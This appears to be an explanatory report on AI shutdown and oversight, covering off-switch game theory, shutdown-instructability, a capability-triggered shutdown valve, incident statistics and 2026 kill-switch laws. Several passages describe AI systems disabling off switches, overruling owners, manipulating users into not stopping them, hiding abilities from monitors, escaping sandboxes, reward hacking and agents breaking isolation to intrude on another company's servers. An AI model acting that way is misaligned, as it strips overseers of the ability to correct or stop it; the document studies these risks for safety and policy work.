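Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never has a reason to disable its off switch if the overseer is perfectly rational, and that it has a reason to preserve the switch if it is also unsure whether its action is good or bad. A robot that is already sure gains nothing by deferring to the overseer, and loses something if the overseer ever makes mistakes. Sometimes the robot should not defer, and their example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not show the child a big red off switch.

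They also derive a condition for cases where the action could have many possible values and the robot's estimates follow a bell curve. Deferring is best when:

σ² × R > |μ| × C

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance of its estimates, which measures its uncertainty. R measures how steeply the overseer's probability of allowing an action rises with the action's true value, and C is the probability that she reverses the robot's best guess. If her choices don't depend on the action's value, R is zero and the robot has no reason to defer, however uncertain it is.

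A designer could make a robot more deferential by making it less sure of its estimates, but this would also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty reduces this value more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Reasons not to defer

The game assumes that the robot can learn what the overseer wants only from her. If it had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

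*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why an AI might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer.

An overseer may also have less information than the machine. Suppose a maintenance program has read a log file showing that an update is safe. Its overseer has not seen the log and would sensibly block the update, so the program serves her better by installing it without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when people have less information than the AI, even an AI assisting a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids shutdown. Allowing limited communication between them can make the AI defer less, although communication might be expected to solve the problem.

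Later versions of the game still support the idea that a machine should be uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain when its overseer has limited rationality, though uncertainty does not guarantee that it will.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that uncertainty alone is not enough. An agent with incomplete preferences does not rank every pair of options. If its utilities are non-Archimedean, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. A designer could use such utilities to make the agent value leaving its off switch alone above any amount of finished work. The switch would then keep working even with a poor overseer, which the original game does not guarantee.

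### When obedience costs value

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a series of orders. The robot treats each order as evidence of how much its owner cares about features of the outcome, such as speed or comfort, then picks the action that best fits its estimate of those preferences.

If the owner always orders what is best for her, the best robot always obeys. If she makes mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of her does better by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are right, so if 80% of her orders are right, it ends up obeying 80% of them. Milli and colleagues imagine a car that should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

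The advantage disappears if the robot's model leaves out something the owner cares about. In simulations, a robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had followed every order. Suppose a delivery robot's model includes distance and cost but not noise. When its owner tells it to take the long way round a hospital at night, it treats the order as a mistake and takes the shorter route past the wards. Like the doctor who knows about the broken leg, the owner knows a decisive fact that the model leaves out, but here the robot overrules her.

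Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. With the estimation method they recommend, a robot that has seen only one order should nearly always find that order reasonable. It can therefore obey every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and count how many it would have found reasonable if it had seen no others. If there are too few, the robot stays obedient. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models of people are better.

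### One overseer, a majority or a veto

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second human to future work, but the example of the +10 or −10 action is easy to extend. Suppose, for illustration, that three overseers each make the wrong choice with probability 0.3, independently of one another.

A majority of the three overseers is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. If any one of them can veto the action, a good action goes ahead with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, since all three must allow it, and a bad action goes ahead with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, since all three must miss the danger.

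| Who decides | Value if the bad outcome costs 10 | Value if the bad outcome costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot acts without asking | 2.0 | −34.0 |
| One overseer | 3.0 | −7.8 |
| Majority of three | 3.84 | −3.9 |
| Veto for any one of three | 1.95 | +1.0 |
| The robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

When the good and bad outcomes are equally large, a majority vote is best, and a veto is slightly worse than not asking anyone because it blocks about two thirds of the good actions. When the bad outcome is a loss of 100, the veto is the only form of oversight that is better than switching the robot off. Process engineers make the same choice when they decide how many sensors must agree before a plant trips.

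The right-hand column is based on the assumption that overseers are as likely to misjudge a loss of 100 as a loss of 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more optimistically, that people err mainly when little is at stake. Under their formula, an overseer who is wrong 30% of the time about ±10 would allow a loss of 100 only about once in 4,800 cases. Deferring to her alone would then be worth +4.2 instead of −7.8. Their assumption is reasonable for people who can see how serious a hazard is, but the operators at La Porte could not.

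Shared errors reduce the value of the veto. Suppose that something, such as a false report from the robot, misleads all three overseers in one case in ten. In the remaining cases they err independently, and each is still wrong 30% of the time overall. With a possible loss of 100, the veto is now worth −1.9, so switching the robot off is better. If the overseers always make the same mistakes, three are no better than one. As with a plant's sensors, vetoes protect better when their holders have different sources of information.

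### When the overseers want different things

These three overseers agree on what a good outcome would be and are only sometimes wrong about which action leads to it. But a system may serve several people, called principals, who want different things.

Suppose an action would make two principals gain 10 each and the third lose 30. A majority would allow it, although the total is a loss of 10. If the third principal would lose only 5, the total is a gain of 15, but she could still block it if each principal has a veto. Neither rule gives the better total in both cases, and comparing totals assumes that everyone's gains and losses count equally.

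Disagreement among the principals also weakens the robot's reason to defer. In the off-switch game, the robot accepts being switched off because the human's decision to do so shows that the action was bad by the standard the robot is trying to meet. But if the robot is trying to maximise the total for all three principals, and already knows that the third loses 5, it learns nothing new when she presses the switch. A designer who wants her to have a working switch must give it to her as a right, whether or not her choice helps the robot maximise the total.

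Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen to explain why better measurement would not settle such conflicts. People's assessments of their own welfare do not combine into a coherent measure of social welfare. Somebody has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and that judgement will inevitably conflict with some people's values.

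Even a vote may not produce an answer if there are more than two options. Suppose three principals rank their options for a system as follows:

| Principal | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep running | Restrict | Shut down |
| B | Restrict | Shut down | Keep running |
| C | Shut down | Keep running | Restrict |

Two of the three prefer running the system to restricting it, two prefer restricting it to shutting it down, and two prefer shutting it down to running it. If they vote on two options at a time, the winner depends on which pair comes first, so whoever chooses the order of the votes has much of the power.

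Carey and Everitt suggest that control by some democratic process may be better than control by individual users, who can make harmful requests. They add that a democratic process can produce inappropriate requests too.

### A reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's reward function, which scores its behaviour, to a contract between an employer and a worker. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 does not mention hurricanes, but the parties probably did not mean to require delivery if one destroyed the crop. Law and custom fill in the missing term. An AI system may have only the reward its designers wrote. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle round the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

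Reward functions are incomplete partly for the reasons Hart gave for the incompleteness of rules. But people also leave gaps in contracts on purpose. They may expect to renegotiate when they know more, or want a third party, such as a court, to settle a question if it arises. Similarly, designers who cannot specify every reason for stopping a system can include an off switch and leave the decision to somebody with better information later.

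The court that decides a contract dispute is independent of both sides. A developer that earns money while its system runs has an interest in whether the system is stopped, so by analogy there is reason to give someone else at least some power to stop it.

Whoever holds the switch also needs information that does not come from the system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a robot expecting people to rewrite its reward function may withhold information to preserve the original.

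They recommend research on AI that can fill gaps as people do, by drawing on law and shared norms. The program in the boat race would then infer that it is meant to finish the race. People might need to stop such a system less often, but it would be judging what its designers meant.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt ask what has to be true for a person to control an AI system by telling it to shut down. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time someone spends talking to it. The chatbot could talk her out of leaving, or respond to a request to stop by opening a new chat window. They define three conditions that together rule this out:

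- **Obedience:** the system shuts down whenever the overseer asks, along with any other systems it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the overseer asks for a shutdown whenever the information she has implies that continuing would be worse than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down does no harm on average.

An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the overseer is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent does no harm on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant overseer asks for a shutdown and the agent obeys. The outcome is therefore at least as good on average as if the agent always stopped, and stopping is harmless because the agent is cautious.

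Obedience alone doesn't stop a system from making itself so indispensable that a sensible overseer would never dare to turn it off, but caution does. Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, so even a perfectly obedient one might have no safe state.

Constant vigilance is hard to maintain, so an alternative is a "shutdown aligned" system, which shuts down whenever it should, even if nobody tells it to. But such a system does not always leave people in control. For example, the chatbot might manipulate its user into giving the wrong instruction, work out what she really wants, and do the opposite of what she said. It would still shut down at the right times, but it would fail if she changed her mind and simply wanted it to obey her. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent stays under control through such changes of mind only if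 it obeys the overseer and ensures that they are vigilant, provided the changes do not make them less vigilant.

Carey and Everitt's proof requires the overseer to be vigilant with probability one. Bainbridge's operator could not meet this standard, and neither could most of the bail judges. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that builds in all three conditions, but it requires a specification of the overseer's values to check vigilance and caution. A designer who had that specification could build a system that pursued those values directly and hardly needed the overseer's instructions. Carey and Everitt also suggest more practical aids, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits and tools that examine a model's internal workings for signs of lying. The holder of the switch therefore needs more than the legal authority to stop a system.

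### A shutdown valve

Even attentive and well-informed people may not want to press the switch, because they would lose the benefits of the system. They may also find a capable AI hard to assess. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes a shutdown that does not depend on their judgement:

1. Developers give the AI the primary goal of being shut down, and the secondary goal of doing useful work.
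2. They run it inside two nested sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a program can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the outer one is as strong as possible.
3. They put a shutdown button between the two.
4. An AI that cannot escape from the inner sandbox cannot reach the button, so it does the useful work.
5. An AI with dangerous abilities escapes from the inner sandbox, presses the button and stops.

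The AI must be able to escape the inner sandbox using any ability that worries the developers. For example, if they fear it will gain unrestricted internet access, they can create a public website that shuts it down as soon as it visits. If they fear it will manipulate people, they can include puzzles about human psychology that are easier than manipulating a real person.

The valve is a trip that the AI's own capability sets off. An AI might try to hide a dangerous ability from an ordinary monitor, but with this valve it has a reason to use that ability to set off the trip.

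Conitzer describes capability as a list of separate abilities, but a single scale is enough to illustrate his informal proof. Suppose an AI can reach the button at level 7 and becomes dangerous at level 10. Developers test an AI at level 5, which keeps working, and then one at level 8, which shuts itself down. They stop there, so nobody builds one at level 10.

This argument depends on four assumptions. The developers must have anticipated every dangerous ability when they designed the inner sandbox. They must test an AI between levels 7 and 10, rather than jump from 5 to 11. The AI must press the button immediately, without first changing the world to ensure that its shutdown succeeds. The developers must stop building stronger AI once this one has shut itself down.

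People have the most control over the last assumption and the strongest reasons to break it. A company whose product keeps shutting itself down can strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer warns that repeating this could lead to an arms race over who will take the bigger risk. Process operators and staff at the London Metal Exchange have likewise disabled automatic protections. Conitzer's proposal automates the stop, as a governor does for a lift, but leaves the restart to people, in this case the developers whose willingness to stop was in doubt.

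A late shutdown could also do harm. Conitzer considers an AI that works well for years until people depend on it, and then finds a way to reach the shutdown button. He suggests using puzzles that an AI will either solve at once or never solve, so that any shutdown comes before people rely on the system.

### Should the machine judge the order?

A completely obedient AI would serve whoever controlled it, including a thief or an official giving an unlawful order. Obedience also does not prevent a system from influencing the orders it receives, as Carey and Everitt's chatbot could. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that an intelligent machine that always does what people ask is not useful and may be unsafe.

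An AI that obeys only the orders it judges to be right can overrule its overseer. According to Milli and colleagues' results, this is most dangerous when the AI's model of people leaves something out, which is also when it most needs correction. Slavkovik and colleagues accept that machines are sometimes wrong too and that operators should in certain cases reject a machine's refusal, so someone must still have final authority.

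The case for disobedience is much stronger for orders to act than for orders to stop. If an AI wrongly refuses an order to forge a document, people can still correct it later, but if it refuses to shut down, they lose the means of correcting that refusal or any other mistake. A system can therefore decline harmful tasks and still accept every authorised shutdown. If stopping immediately would be dangerous, as in a car on a motorway, designers can specify a safe sequence in advance, such as pulling over first.

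The word "authorised" is needed because an AI agent that shuts down for any stranger is easy to sabotage. A machine can check a person's credentials by applying a rule and still leave that person to judge whether the system should stop.

Somebody has to decide who receives those credentials. The off-switch game assumes there is an overseer and models when a machine should defer to her. Carey and Everitt's definitions describe what she must be able to do, but neither they nor the game gives her the authority to do it. The law has not settled the matter either. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure, but Perez observes that such requirements rarely specify who may use it.

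## How are AI systems stopped in practice, and by whom?

Perez found no stop of any kind in about 80% of the incidents he analysed from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses.

The database held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer the questions separately for the other 1,400. The models first judged whether AI was central to the harm, which excluded 187 incidents and left 1,213. For each of these, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had settled on before applying it to the full set.

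| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

Built-in cutoffs, the closest equivalent to an automatic trip, were the rarest kind of stop. Institutions stopped the systems in the other 87% of cases. For example, in 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch after it produced racist output, and in 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

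The number of stops depends on what qualifies as one. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and the suspension counts as a stop. A shopping mall docked its security robots within days of one hitting a child, but this does not count because the harm had already happened. The pedestrian had also already died when Uber suspended its tests, so it is not obvious why the two cases are classified differently.

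### Missing authority and missing technology

The models classified all 1,213 incidents as stoppable in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody, like the riders at Davis station, already had the means to stop the system but did not use them. In the other 632, either nobody had built the necessary technology, or it existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or make someone else use it.

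AI systems can go unstopped for lack of technology or lack of authority. When a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in 2016, its cameras did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and no device of the time could have stopped the car. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, would have been easy to switch off, but the courts that heard challenges to it did not do so, and no other body had the job of reviewing or suspending it.

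Which of the two was missing varied greatly with the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

Authority was the missing element less often when systems were more autonomous. It was the missing element in 87% of cases for systems that only produce an output, 58% for systems that assist a person's decision, and 14% for systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. The figures are better evidence about driverless cars than about the agents that worry alignment researchers, because the last group contains few AI agents of the kind that now write code and use the internet. Of its 30 cases of missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and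 only 6 software agents.

Only two incidents involved a system that continued after people tried to stop it. In 2022, a driverless taxi run by Cruise pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up the same political topic in answers to unrelated questions, despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

The 80% figure for incidents without a stop covers only reported failures. People probably stop AI systems more often than it suggests, because when an engineer notices a fault and switches a program off, there may be nothing to report.

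The use of language models as coders adds a different uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since a coder who always answered "no stop" would usually be right. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

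Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.46 for what had stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. The first score implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement. Both scores are modest, although kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category.

Agreement between the two models does not guarantee accuracy either, because both can be wrong together, just as a plant's sensors can fail together. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed, and changed five.

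The split between authority and technology is the least certain result. There is no measure of how often the coders agreed on it, and it depends on how deepfakes and other fabricated content spread through online platforms are classified. The coding counts these as cases of missing authority, although reliable screening before publication is not technically feasible. Moving 190 of the 506 authority cases to technology would make the two categories equal. The contrast between physical and other harms is large, but the overall 80% share for authority could change considerably if such content were classified differently.

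### A government order in June 2026

Two episodes in the summer of 2026 happened too late to be included in the database. In the first, a government stopped a product three days after it went on sale.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

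This is Ashby's problem of too few responses: an order aimed at one group of users also cut off everyone else.

Officials made this decision by judgement, with no published criterion for when to intervene. They cited a demonstrated way to bypass the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, and the directive is unpublished. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the order prevented a serious hazard or was the equivalent of a false trip.

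Fable 5 was restored in a more orderly way than it was stopped. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the demonstrated method, and access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez points out that most legal provisions for stopping AI barely cover how a system should be restarted.

Aviation law covers restarts much more fully. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, followed by European regulators on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. The American order took effect before anyone had established the cause, but a statute gave the FAA emergency powers to issue it. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, after publishing the corrections that every aircraft needed before it could fly.

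Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set by statute and based on technical facts. No such process existed. An executive order signed a week before the directive had made explicit that it did not authorise compulsory approval of new models. At about the same time, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It did so under protest, although its agreements with the government were voluntary.

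### An intrusion stopped from outside

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team, using its own AI agents, detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

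Like a lift's governor, Hugging Face could act without knowing the cause of the problem. It had authority over its own computers and evidence that someone was misusing them. But it could not switch off agents that an unidentified organisation was running elsewhere. If the agents had moved on to another company, that company would have had to detect them itself. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at their source, but did not yet know that they were responsible for the misuse.

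Organisations that cannot stop other people's agents can still control access to their own systems. Jason Rebholz, a co-founder of Evoke Security, says in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that a universal kill switch is close to impossible today, and compares it to shutting down the internet worldwide. He advises companies to control the agents they run and keep outside agents from abusing their systems.

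Brian Trzupek of DigiCert recommends giving each group of AI agents its own identity, so that staff can revoke that group's access without stopping everything else. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular suggests routing agents' requests through a gateway that checks for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in requests or repeated denials of permission. He also recommends credentials that expire.

An agent with such credentials loses its permissions unless a person or program renews them. This protects against a forgotten agent, but it can also cut one off halfway through a payroll run. The security firms recommending these controls have an interest in selling them, and IT Brew gives no figures for how often the controls miss dangerous behaviour or interrupt harmless work.

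### From a pledge to pause to a judgement

AI developers can also pause their own work before releasing a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for managing the risks of more capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version in February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The version in force from July covers three situations involving competitors and commits the company to delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of them.

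The old pledge was less precise than a trading halt, because Anthropic had to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. But once it judged them inadequate, the response was fixed. Under the new policy, Anthropic also has to judge its position relative to competitors and how much delay is needed, so the response now depends on its judgement too.

The argument for this change is that a pause by one company may prevent little harm if its competitors carry on. Let H be the harm expected from continuing without adequate safeguards, and f the share of that harm that competitors would cause anyway if the company paused. Then:

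harm prevented by pausing = H(1 − f)

If H is 100, the pause prevents 10 when f is 0.9 and 80 when f is 0.2. A fixed rule requires the same pause in both cases. If the company that pauses is more careful than its competitors, losing its lead could make the outcome worse. The formula does not include this effect.

The argument against is that nobody can measure f directly, and the company choosing the figure earns money when the figure is high. Its competitors can reason the same way, so each continues because it expects the others to, even if all would prefer a general pause. Kydland and Prescott's case for rules applies because a competitor has less reason to hold back if it expects Anthropic to abandon its commitment under pressure.

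A voluntary pledge cannot fully solve this problem because the company that made it can rewrite it, as Anthropic did. The argument about competitors is a good reason to doubt pauses by a single company, but a much weaker reason to leave the decision to each company, because an enforceable rule covering all of them would reduce f.

Some people in the industry have asked for this kind of coordination. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to slow the automation of AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies and coordinating checks as models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. As Perez observes, these proposals concern how fast companies build new systems and do not settle who may stop one that is already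 running.

### The pauses that companies chose

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, still committed OpenAI to halting further development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of dangerous capability until the company had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools.

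This was narrower than a halt to development, because work that met the new controls could continue. It also shows that a threshold can leave much to human judgement, since the framework has a rule for a model that has reached the Critical level, but OpenAI had to decide what to do about a model that might have reached it.

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed two earlier interventions that it had not announced at the time. In February it had rolled back the training of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers intended. In April it had frozen some of the environments it used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its behaviour.

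Anthropic's February rollback came in the same month as its weaker pledge, so the company did use its discretion at least once. A rollback also discards work, so it sacrifices more than adding security controls does. But OpenAI's pause was easier for outsiders to assess, because the company announced it promptly and linked it to a published threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic knew about the rollback in February, so outsiders could not ask then whether it was enough.

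Each company itself detected the problem, chose the response, carried it out and decided when to resume. Outsiders learn about the pauses a company discloses, but not about those its managers considered and rejected. This makes it hard to say how well either company uses its discretion.

The companies' published frameworks also focus on development and release. Under its framework, Google DeepMind withholds deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable. According to Perez, none of the frameworks from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI commits the company to ensuring that it can interrupt a model already in use.

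### What the law requires

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible, and only three of those apply to an AI system in operation: the European Union's AI Act, a South Korean law on digital services and Vietnam's AI law. The others mostly concern stopping a service or a particular use of it.

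Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to include a stop button that overseers in the organisation using the system can press. That organisation must suspend use in certain circumstances, but no public authority can press the button itself. The requirement does not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

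The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can require a provider to restrict such a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 14 requires the system to halt in a safe state but does not define one. Stopping one part of a system can make the rest unsafe, as happened in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. An engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the town, using both hand brakes and air brakes to hold it. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. This was the right response to the fire, but the locomotive had been supplying the air brakes, and their pressure slowly leaked away. The train rolled into the town and exploded,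 killing 47 people. People could similarly switch off the AI-run electricity network that Carey and Everitt imagine and forget something that depends on it.

South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, unless the company has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the government. Vietnamese law divides the responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can order them to do so.

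The United States has no general law for stopping a running AI system. California and New York have laws requiring large developers to report serious safety incidents, though New York's takes effect in January 2027. Reporting an incident does not give officials the power to end it. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and has no provision for halting a system.

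### The AI Kill Switch Act

Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, addresses these questions more fully than existing American law does.

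The bill would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes how it would work:

1. The company must keep the technical ability to limit users' access, reduce computing power, disable particular functions or shut the system down.
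2. An incident occurs, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown order, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.
3. The secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting other officials, determines that the incident qualifies and orders a response in proportion to it.
4. The company carries out the order, keeps the model and its records, and confirms what it has done.
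5. Officials can verify this through audits, data and inspections.

The bill therefore combines fixed figures with judgement. It sets a threshold of ten deaths, but somebody must still decide whether the AI's conduct was unintended and which response is proportionate. The company would have to shut the system down itself, as officials would have no direct access to its servers. Defying an emergency order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

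The July attack on Hugging Face prompted the bill, but the bill might not have covered it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and it applies to systems offered to other people. The attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, makes a broader objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government probably could not use such a power quickly enough against a cyber intrusion, and that companies may do only what the law requires instead of competing to be safer. The July attack supports his point about speed, since OpenAI itself took days to find the source. That point is less persuasive against the duty to maintain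 a switch, which would be useful to a company even if the government never gave an order.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027; otherwise its sponsors will have to introduce it again. A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button". The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, covers transparency, audits and incident reports, and its original text would stop states from adding their own obligations in those areas. Democrats will control both houses in January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

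### California's proposed shutdown power

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, the kind of danger that Lac-Mégantic illustrates.

A later Californian bill, the PAUSE Act, which did not become law, proposed an automatic stop for a single conversation. If a user of a companion chatbot expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed what the user said. Only the restart would have needed a person, as with a lift that has stopped automatically for going too fast.

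Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch after the summer's hacking incidents. On 18 September 2026, he signed an executive order asking state agencies and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The order did not itself require companies to install a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). One of the four experts was Gillian Hadfield, who had compared AI reward functions with incomplete contracts.

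The resulting report recommends that developers show that they can shut down their models. It also recommends letting the state order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could order a shutdown only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. An investigation would follow each order.

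These terms address several weaknesses of the federal order against Anthropic in June. A company could contest the evidence, and officials would have to consider something narrower than a full withdrawal. However, "compelling evidence" is still a standard, and the proposal cannot ensure that officials receive the evidence in time. Because the companies hold most of it, the report also recommends independent testing and faster incident reports.

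In late November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. The legislative expert Chris Micheli said that was unlikely in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026). All pending bills had lapsed when the old session ended on 30 November. The new legislature was due to meet only briefly on 7 December, then recess until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office.

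On 1 December Newsom announced plans for another executive order so that agencies could start preparing for laws that did not yet exist, as CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports. Becerra has said he wants "real shutdown authority" in the law. Under the proposed scheme, California's officials cannot order a company to shut down a model until the legislature grants them that authority.

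## How can automatic triggers and human judgement be divided?

Most systems divide the steps of an intervention between machines and people. Designers do this in several ways, each of which works only under certain conditions.

### Stop by machine, restart by person

In lifts and process plants, a machine can stop the system, but a person has to diagnose the problem and restart the system. This works only if the system is safe when stopped and someone has the time and knowledge to investigate. It fails when restarting becomes a habit, because an operator who resets the same trip every week without asking why it happened gives the plant little more protection than an automatic restart would.

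A restart can take far more work than the stop. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, but took 20 months to let it fly again. Perez treats the grounding as the start of a sequence:

1. **Halt.** The FAA barred the aircraft from flying, but let those already in the air make their "soonest planned landing".
2. **Investigation.** The fault lay in the way MCAS interacted with its sensor, the pilots and the certification process, so replacing a broken part would not have cured it.
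3. **Repair.** The aircraft needed new software, and its return also required new training.
4. **Validation.** Regulators reviewed the changes and recertified the aircraft.
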